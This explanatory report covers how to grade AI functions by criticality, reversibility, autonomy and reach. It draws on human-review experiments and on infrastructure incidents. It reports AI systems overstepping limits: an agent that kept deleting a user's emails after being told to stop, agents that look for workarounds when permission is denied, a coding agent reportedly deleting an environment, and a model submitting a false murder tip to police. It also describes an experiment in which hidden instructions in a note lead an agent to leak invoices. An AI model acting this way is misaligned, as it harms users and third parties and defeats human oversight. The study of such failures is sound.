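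Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a mathematical measure of degree. They wanted to train AI agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. It then averages how much harder every possible state has become to reach:

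*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*r*₀(*s*) − *r*₁(*s*), 0)

Here *N* is the number of possible states, *r*₀(*s*) is how easily the agent could reach state *s* from the baseline, and *r*₁(*s*) is how easily it can reach *s* now. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. In one version, slow recovery counts as a partial loss because reachability falls by 1% for each step needed. A state 100 steps away, for example, scores about 0.37.

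Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. The agent can break vases but not mend them. If speed doesn't count, breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, so *d* is 1/2. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, so *d* is 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

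Relative reachability ranks the two cases correctly, but it counts states without weighing their value. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one scores 1/2 and breaking all of them scores almost 1, so breaking them all counts as only about twice as bad. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. They also write that the exact calculation is impractical beyond very small simulated worlds, so no grid company could use it directly.

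Their experiments do show why the choice of baseline matters in practice. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent penalised for departing from the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided this. People who repair errors also have to choose a baseline. If benefit rates rose in April, an office that wrongly stopped a payment in March should put the claimant where they would be now without the error, not where they were in March.

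### Adding up delay and permanent harm

For an operator, money is a more practical measure than reachable states. A simple formula separates the harm that grows until people fix an error from the harm they can never fix:

expected annual loss = *n*[*c*(*D* + *R*) + *qK*]

Here *n* is the number of errors a year, and *c* is the loss per unit of time while an error lasts. *D* is the *detection delay*, the time between a wrong action and someone noticing it, and *R* is the time recovery then takes. *q* is the chance that an error causes permanent harm, and *K* is the loss from that harm.

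The two examples below use invented numbers. In one, an AI system makes errors forecasting electricity demand, a few of which could contribute to a major blackout. In the other, an AI system makes wrong decisions about benefits, and claimants often have to wait for an appeal.

| | Grid forecasting errors | Wrong benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year (*n*) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Loss while an error lasts (*c*) | €50,000 an hour | €20 a day |
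| Detection and recovery (*D* + *R*) | 0.5 hours | 400 days |
| Chance of permanent harm (*q*) | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Cost of permanent harm (*K*) | €2 billion | €50,000 |
| Cost of delay per error | €25,000 | €8,000 |
| Expected permanent harm per error | €200,000 | €2,500 |
| **Expected annual loss** | **€2.25 million** | **€10.5 million** |

Rare permanent harm accounts for almost 90% of the grid's expected loss, while delay accounts for about three-quarters of the loss from benefit decisions. The two operators should therefore spend their money differently. Halving the time to detect and recover from errors would save the benefits office €4 million a year but the grid company only €125,000. Halving *q* would save the grid company €1 million, so it would gain far more from a safeguard that stops a bad forecast from leading to a blackout.

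On these numbers the benefit decisions cost more, although each one looks minor and staff can correct most of them. But the ranking depends on the grid company's *q*, which nobody can measure well. With 10 errors a year and a *q* of 0.0001, the company would see permanent harm about once in 1,000 years, so it can't use its own records to check *q*. If *q* were actually 0.001, the company's expected loss would be €20.25 million, nearly twice that of the benefits office.

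The average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. The benefits office loses roughly the same amount every year, while the grid company loses €250,000 in a normal year and €2 billion in a very bad one. A company that could not survive the very bad year should give it more weight than the formula does.

The formula holds *q* fixed, but delay often raises it. A claimant who goes without money for a year is more likely to lose their home than one who waits a week. Faster correction would then save the benefits office more than the calculated amount.

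Pricing *K* is harder still. Sunstein argues that some losses, such as the extinction of a species or the loss of a friendship, are different in kind from a loss of money. A price can still help an operator compare precautions, but it can also make a harm look repairable when it isn't. It is better to list such harms by name beside the total, so that whoever sets the tier sees both "families lose their homes" and a sum in euros.

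### Why it can be worth paying to keep a way back

The formula assumes the operator already has estimates of what can go wrong. With a new AI system, the operator learns much of this later, which makes reversibility more valuable.

Two economic analyses imply that a decision-maker should count the lost chance to choose later as a disadvantage of acting now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed irreversible development. In the example that Sunstein recounts, the authorities can preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, but they can't restore an ancient forest once it is logged. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests.

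Suppose a land registry can use AI to transcribe its paper deeds. If it does this now, it gains €10 million. Next year, it will learn from other registries whether the software is accurate, and the chance that it is accurate is 50%. If it is, the registry gains another €20 million. If it isn't, and the registry has shredded the paper deeds, it loses €30 million in disputes over who owns what.

| Choice | Now | If the software is accurate | If it isn't | Expected value |
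|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and shred the paper | 10 | +20 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | +20 | 0 | 10 |
| Transcribe and keep the paper | 10 | +20 | 0 | 20 |

Shredding the paper originals is worth 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5. Waiting is worth ½ × 20 = 10, because the registry gives up the first 10 but then acts only if it learns that the software works. Keeping the paper is worth 10 + ½ × 20 = 20, because the registry takes the early gain and can return to the originals if the software fails.

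A planner who replaces next year's uncertain result with its average, −5, would shred the paper now. Shredding would still seem to be worth 10 − 5 = 5, while waiting would seem to be worth nothing, because using the software next year would lose money on average. The planner mistakenly ignores that someone who waits can respond to the news. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for people who don't mind risk.

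The OECD describes *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 10, because waiting is worth 10 with next year's information and nothing without it. The table also shows how much it is worth to be able to undo the decision. Storing the paper is better than shredding it if storage costs less than 15, and better than waiting if it costs less than 10.

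The argument for waiting has limits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone went ahead with the development. If no other registry tries the software, this one learns nothing by waiting a year, so the wait has no value. Shredding the paper would then be better than waiting, though keeping it would be better still. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very reluctant to give up benefits now for more later.

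Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein gives the example of climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks too. If the registry's deeds are already rotting in a damp cellar, a year's delay will destroy some of them. The operator has to compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting.

Operators learn much of what they know about an AI agent by running it, so a reversible trial is often better than waiting. But they learn from a trial only if they notice the errors. A grid company can compare a demand forecast with actual demand the next day. A benefits office that takes 400 days to discover and correct a wrong decision could finish a one-year trial before it had corrected any of the agent's mistakes.

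## Grading how much the AI does without a person

Criticality and reversibility describe the harm a function can do. The next step is to grade the AI by how much it would decide and do without a person's approval. Engineers have graded machines this way since the 1970s, and the newer scales for AI agents are partly based on theirs.

### Older scales

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person. VentureBeat quotes some of the levels in between. At level 3, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few" options and a person chooses. At level 6, it gives the person "a restricted time to veto" before it acts, so it goes ahead if the person is away and doesn't respond.

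In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that can be automated into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A smoke alarm detects smoke by itself but leaves people to decide what to do, while a sprinkler system also puts water on the fire.

The best-known scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one part of a city. These grades can have legal consequences. According to interface, a think tank, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car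 to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The examples in the table are not from their paper.

| Level and role | What the person does | Restoring power after a line fault | Reviewing a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
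| 1. Operator | Directs the work and asks for help | An engineer plans the switching and asks the agent how heavily each line is loaded | A caseworker decides the claim and asks the agent to find the relevant rule |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The engineer and the agent each plan part of the network | The agent checks income records while the caseworker interviews the claimant |
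| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent draws up the plan and asks which customers to reconnect first | The agent assesses the claim and asks how to treat irregular income |
| 4. Approver | Signs off important actions and helps when the agent is stuck | The agent prepares every step, and the engineer approves before any switch moves | The agent writes the decision, and the caseworker approves before any payment changes |
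| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down | The agent restores the power alone | The agent decides and changes the payment alone |

The role names are somewhat ambiguous. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an emergency off switch, while Safin and Balta, who adapt the scale for public offices, let the observer step in. A rulebook that permits an agent to work "under observation" should therefore specify what the observer can do.

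The "user" in this scale can also be another AI agent. An agent that needs a second agent's approval would be at level 4, even though no person approves anything. The pair belongs at level 5 when the scale is used to decide what AI may do without a person.

One function can also have two levels. Safin and Balta describe a public organisation that uses AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. In an early design, an expert approved every dispatch. As the software became more accurate, the designers kept this step only for cases where the software's confidence is low. Those cases run at level 4, and the rest run at level 5. This saves a lot of work, but if the software picks the wrong department with high confidence, nobody checks the document before it goes out.

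People also need to know their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

### Keeping capability and reach separate

A car graded level 4 can drive itself and is meant to. If an operator grades AI agents the same way, an update that makes an agent more capable also permits it to do more on its own, without anyone deciding that it should.

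*Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at ExxonMobil, grades what an AI agent can do alone separately from what it is allowed to do alone. The agent's capability sets the most autonomy it can have, and the company chooses a level at or below that according to the risk. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person supervises it and approves important repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could act on its findings, but the company lets it only give advice, because its conclusions are hard to check and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

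Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

ExxonMobil's own scale still combines autonomy with reversibility. At its middle level, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible or have some other protection. An operator who has already rated reversibility would count it twice with this scale.

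Operational reach also needs its own grade. Safin and Balta use five steps. The agent can work only with text that someone gives it, use safe internal tools, read outside sources, make changes that are easy to undo, or make changes that are hard to undo. If a single grade covers both reach and autonomy, an agent with access to everything looks harmless as long as it asks first, even though its safety depends entirely on whether it does ask.

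*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. It could not have done this without permission to delete emails. Refusing an agent's request may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to finish the task when a user denies permission.

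### What people allow in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in February 2026 of 998,481 *tool calls* by AI agents. Each call is a single use of a tool, such as one search or one sent email. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That 0.8% is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible, so agents seem to use such tools rarely. But it is still about 8,000 calls, and we can't tell from the overall 73% figure how many of those a person approved.

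The company also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks before each action. Users can choose to approve every action automatically instead. Those who had used the agent fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Counting the work between a user's instruction and the agent's stopping as one turn, they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

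Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The company concludes that legally requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is plausible for software, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. But Anthropic sells the agent, and its data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

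People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where errors are probably harder to spot. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch a screen closely.

The study covers only one provider's models, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, so it provides little evidence about power stations or benefits offices. Claude labelled the calls. Staff who checked the labels found that some recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real work.

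### Whether reviewers catch errors

Naming an approver helps only if that person refuses the wrong actions. Approvers may fail to do this because of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve without much thought after many requests, or *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

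Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
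| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers might do better because they have training and something to lose. They might also do worse, because unsafe requests are much rarer at work and people are less alert to rare errors.

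Better displays can also mislead the people using them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

In Yan's experiment, which used a more everyday setting, people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed an average of 40% of these seven. Some of these approvals were arguably reasonable, since 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the figure to 32%, but the remaining approvals include letting the agent read private messages and permanently delete a timesheet.

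Another group could set rules in advance and so had fewer requests to answer, about 11 instead of 18. They mostly chose the rule "ask me" and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that fewer requests alone don't make people more careful.

Fatigue also appears outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do to the files.

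Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

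A newer experiment found a milder effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The experts' estimates improved overall with AI, but they abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

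How well people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate people made no clear difference. People flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure.

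Reviewers may overlook unfairness in the same way. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups did this more often than they followed wrong advice. Human approval therefore blocks some harmless actions even when it stops unsafe ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, and reviewers perform as they did with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. They would stop about 76 unsafe actions and refuse about 1,400 harmless ones. Even before counting the reviewers' pay, review is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does more than about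 18 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is likely for large bank transfers but not for orders of packing tape.

### Whether they have time

A person who supervises an agent without approving each action has to stop an error within the intervention window, *W*. This is possible only if

*D* + *J* + *S* < *W*

where *D* is the detection delay, *J* is the time the person needs to judge what is wrong, and *S* is the time it takes to stop the action. Suppose an agent opens the wrong valve and a tank will overflow in four minutes. If an alarm sounds after one minute, the operator needs 30 seconds to understand it and the valve takes a minute to close, there are 90 seconds to spare. If the alarm sounds after three minutes, the tank overflows, however good the operator is.

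Judging an action takes much longer than reacting to a signal, so human reaction time is a poor guide to *J*. Most people can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each request, and the median in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was between 16 and 39 seconds. People in both experiments already had the request in front of them and were doing nothing else.

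Requiring approval beforehand avoids a race between the person and the agent, because the agent waits for an answer. This works only if the function can wait. An engineer can take a minute to approve a plan for reconnecting customers, but a device that disconnects a faulty power line has to act within a fraction of a second. A person can approve that device's settings in advance, but not each action.

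The number of requests matters too. At 33 seconds each, one reviewer can handle about 870 in an eight-hour day without breaks. An agent that makes 10,000 requests a day would need 12 reviewers. Two reviewers would have less than six seconds for each request.

### Choosing a level

An operator should count a person as a safeguard only if that person can see an error, understand it and stop it in time. Otherwise, the operator should grade the function as if the agent acted alone, even if the organisation chart shows a person overseeing it. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to take an action can be about as risky as a level 5 agent that takes the same action.

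One of the two tasks in the table is restoring power. With the agent at level 4, the engineer who approves the plan passes. The engineer can see the state of the network and has the training to recognise a dangerous step. Nothing happens until the engineer answers, and the main harm from waiting is a slightly longer power cut.

Suppose a caseworker approves 800 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 36 seconds, from one-paragraph summaries written by an AI agent. If the agent misreads a payslip, the summary repeats the mistake and the caseworker can't see it. Showing the payslip on the screen would help, but 36 seconds is still too short to check a claimant's income against the rules. The office could cut the caseload, or it could notify claimants and hold each change for two weeks, since claimants know what they earn and may spot the error at once.

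Operators should measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a benefits office can't assume its reviewers miss errors at the same rate as radiologists. Activity logs are not enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, cautions that a reviewer who clicks very little may be thinking hard, while a busy one may be checking superficially. A more direct method is to slip known errors into the reviewer's normal work, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches. A caseworker who approves 30 of 100 planted errors would let through roughly 30% of similar real ones, and the operator can use that figure when it sets the tier.

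## Tracing how minor failures reach core systems

The ratings so far treat each function on its own. But a benefits office can't pay anybody if its staff can't sign in, even though a failed sign-in harms nobody directly. Dependencies like this one let a fault in a minor function stop or corrupt a critical one, even if the operator has rated both correctly.

Six incidents since 2021 show how faults spread, or nearly spread, from one system to another. An AI agent took the wrong action in one incident and reportedly in a second. The other four involved people and ordinary software, but an AI agent in the same position would be connected to the same systems.

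### Six incidents

The Colonial Pipeline carries fuel from refineries on the American Gulf Coast and supplies roughly 45% of what the East Coast consumes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). In 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into the company's office network through an old virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff log in from outside. Chief executive Joseph Blount told a Senate committee that the VPN required a password but no second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message (Carrier Management, 2021). Colonial no longer intended the VPN to be in use, so it would probably have been missing from any list of functions to rate.

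The attack on Colonial Pipeline hit office computers. On 7 May the operations supervisor halted the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the operational technology that controls it, "if it had not already", according to testimony quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, much of which the Justice Department later recovered. It began pumping again on 12 May, but was still restarting financial systems a month after the attack, and Blount, its CEO, said full restoration could take months.

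CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new kinds of attack. It released a faulty one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The main fault was that the file called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, as The Hacker News (2024) explained. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

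Most customers would have rated these CrowdStrike update files as low in criticality. If one arrives late, a computer can't detect the newest attacks for a few hours, and if its rules are wrong, the software may block a harmless program. Some customers deliberately ran an older version of CrowdStrike's program in case a new one had faults, but this precaution didn't cover the files. According to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024), the update crashed over 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare.

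CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed did so again when restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The third incident began in an address list. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and its customers' software finds the DynamoDB database service by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs keep these addresses current. One writes plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of the other carry out the plans, working independently so that one can fail without harm.

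On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for Northern Virginia, another copy had installed a much newer plan and was starting to delete old ones. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the other copy then deleted because of its age. This left the address empty, and the software could not repair it.

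Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the address after about two and a half hours, but by then other systems were failing:

- The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to keep track of them. When the database came back, this system tried to re-register so many servers that its requests timed out before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this.
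- Once customers could start new virtual servers again, a backlog of network settings left many of them without a working connection.
- Automatic health checks tested these servers too early and took healthy equipment out of service, until engineers switched the automatic removal off.

The disruption ended after about 14 and a half hours, though AWS needed 28 hours to repair the last of its data warehouses. A careful rater would have judged the address software highly critical, because so many services need DynamoDB. But a high rating doesn't prevent a failure, and AWS had already built in spare copies.

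In one of the smaller failures, AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account details began returning invalid data, which blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. The designers had arranged to bypass this system if it stopped responding, but not if it returned invalid data.

Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. After its engineers changed the permissions on a database, a query began to return duplicate entries in a list of features for a machine-learning model used to distinguish bots from human visitors. The list grew past its limit of 200 entries, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed, according to Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), a summary of the company's account. Service had largely recovered by 14:30 UTC, about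 three hours after the trouble began, and fully recovered by 17:06.

A rater might have judged this list to be of low or moderate criticality, since a site can run for an afternoon with slightly worse bot detection. The model itself made no errors, but the traffic software could not run without the list, and nobody had set it up to fall back on the previous one.

The fifth incident is disputed. In December 2025, AWS engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, when it chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to a Financial Times report cited in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. This reportedly interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant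 blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the change did not require a second person's approval, as it normally would.

Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says this can happen with any developer tool, with or without AI. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident affecting AWS "entirely false". The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

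The two accounts of the December incident are partly compatible. Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, so the agent's operational reach was too wide. If the newspaper is right, the agent then used that reach badly. Either way, Cost Explorer would have rated low in criticality, and the failure apparently didn't spread beyond it.

The last incident began as a test on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything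 or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The police confirmed that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), so detection took 72 days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

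Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases "minimal". That describes what happened fairly, but spam filtering on somebody else's website prevented the harm. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or sent them after an innocent person. A rater who thought of the function as "run a test" would have rated its criticality low, though "write to any public website" would have been a more accurate name for it.

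| Incident | First component | Likely rating on its own | Path | Core service hit | Recovery time | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Old VPN login | Unrated | Shared credentials, then precautionary shutdown | Fuel supply | 5 days; months for office systems | None |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | File of detection data | Low | Shared supplier | Airlines, banks, healthcare | 10 days for about 99% of computers | None in the fault |
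| AWS, October 2025 | Software that updates addresses | High | Shared supplier | Cloud services | 14.5 hours; 28 for the last repairs | None |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Feature list for bot detection | Low or moderate | Shared supplier | Access to websites | 3 hours for most traffic; 6 in full | The list fed an AI model, which did not cause the fault |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Setup of a cost-reporting tool | Low | Shared credentials | None | About 13 hours | An agent reportedly made the change; Amazon blames permissions |
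| False murder tip, 2026 | Web-browsing test | Low | Contact with outside systems | None, because the tip went to spam | 72 days to detect | An AI model sent the tip |

### Four kinds of path

In the CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and October AWS incidents, the fault spread through a *shared supplier*. A fault in security software can disable both an airline and a hospital that are otherwise unconnected, and spare computers don't help if they run the same software. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a component, supplier or model. To find such risks, an airline has to examine its suppliers and their suppliers as well as its own systems.

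*Shared credentials* are logins or permissions that open several systems. One stolen password let criminals into Colonial's office network, and Kiro reportedly had all of its engineer's permissions. Giving an agent a person's login is convenient, but it also gives the agent access to systems unrelated to its task. An operator can find these paths by listing everything each login can change, rather than what its owner normally does with it.

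In a *precautionary shutdown*, people stop a working system because they no longer trust something near it. Jaguar Land Rover did this after a cyberattack in 2025. This path is easy to miss in a diagram of data flows, which shows only what a system needs to run. AI can also trigger shutdowns. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the false tip and similar cases.

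*Contact with outside systems* differs from the other paths because the owner of the affected system may have no relationship with the operator. Only Anthropic could have traced this dependency in advance, because the Philadelphia police had not bought, installed or approved anything from the company. Attackers can also use this kind of path, for example by switching on many household appliances at once to disturb a power grid.

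These six incidents don't show how often minor faults spread, because contained failures leave few public reports. AWS promises a public summary when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact". The Cost Explorer incident became widely known through a newspaper's sources, and the false tip became known because Anthropic found it in its own logs. If a company made 500 faulty changes a year and 498 stopped where they started, outsiders would read about the other two and might conclude that faulty changes usually spread.

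The published cases are still good evidence that a minor failure can reach a core system. To estimate how often this happens, an operator needs its own records of faults that didn't spread. Those records also show which safeguard stopped each fault, and whether it was intended to. Aviation has collected reports of such near misses for decades. In the United States, pilots can report them confidentially to NASA.

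### Why some systems spread failures

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained large accidents by two properties of the systems involved. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a system with *tight coupling*, steps follow one another quickly, with little spare time or stock to interrupt them.

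A university is complex but loosely coupled: a timetable clash can have odd effects, but staff have days to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he argued that a serious one will eventually happen however careful the staff are.

The October AWS outage fits this account well. Perrow warned that safety devices can add complexity, and AWS was running three copies of one program for safety when an interaction between two of them caused the failure. A service's address then vanished immediately, leaving no time to intervene.

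A weakness of Perrow's theory is that almost any system looks complex after it has failed in a surprising way. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem complex and tightly coupled, and found that they had run for years with very few serious accidents. They credited training, spare staff and a habit of reporting errors. So Perrow's two properties are better used as warning signs than as a prediction.

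Coupling is usually easier to change than complexity. A company can seldom make its software simple, but it can hold an order for an hour before sending it. AI agents tend to tighten coupling by removing delays. When a clerk took a day to forward a request, colleagues had a chance to spot a mistake. If an agent forwards it in two seconds, they lose that chance without anyone having decided to remove it.

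### A threshold for collapse

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) gave a mathematical account of how two networks can cause each other to fail. Italy's 2003 blackout partly motivated the work.

In a hypothetical system, power stations form one network and control computers form another, with random links inside each network. A station or computer works only while it is connected to its network's main cluster. Each station is also paired with one computer, and neither works without the other.

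If some of the stations fail, their computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. The stations that need those computers then stop too, which cuts off more stations. This continues until the failures stop spreading or nothing is left running.

Let *p* be the share of stations that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per member, and *S* the share still working at the end. For a single network,

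*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

A station has to survive the damage, which has probability *p*, and at least one of its links has to lead to the main cluster, which has probability 1 − e^(−*kS*). With two interdependent networks, the station and its computer both need such a link, so the second factor appears twice:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

When *S* is small, 1 − e^(−*kS*) is close to *kS*. The first equation then becomes roughly *S* = *pkS*, and a main cluster can exist only if *p* is greater than 1/*k*. For the second equation, *p* has to be at least about 2.455/*k*.

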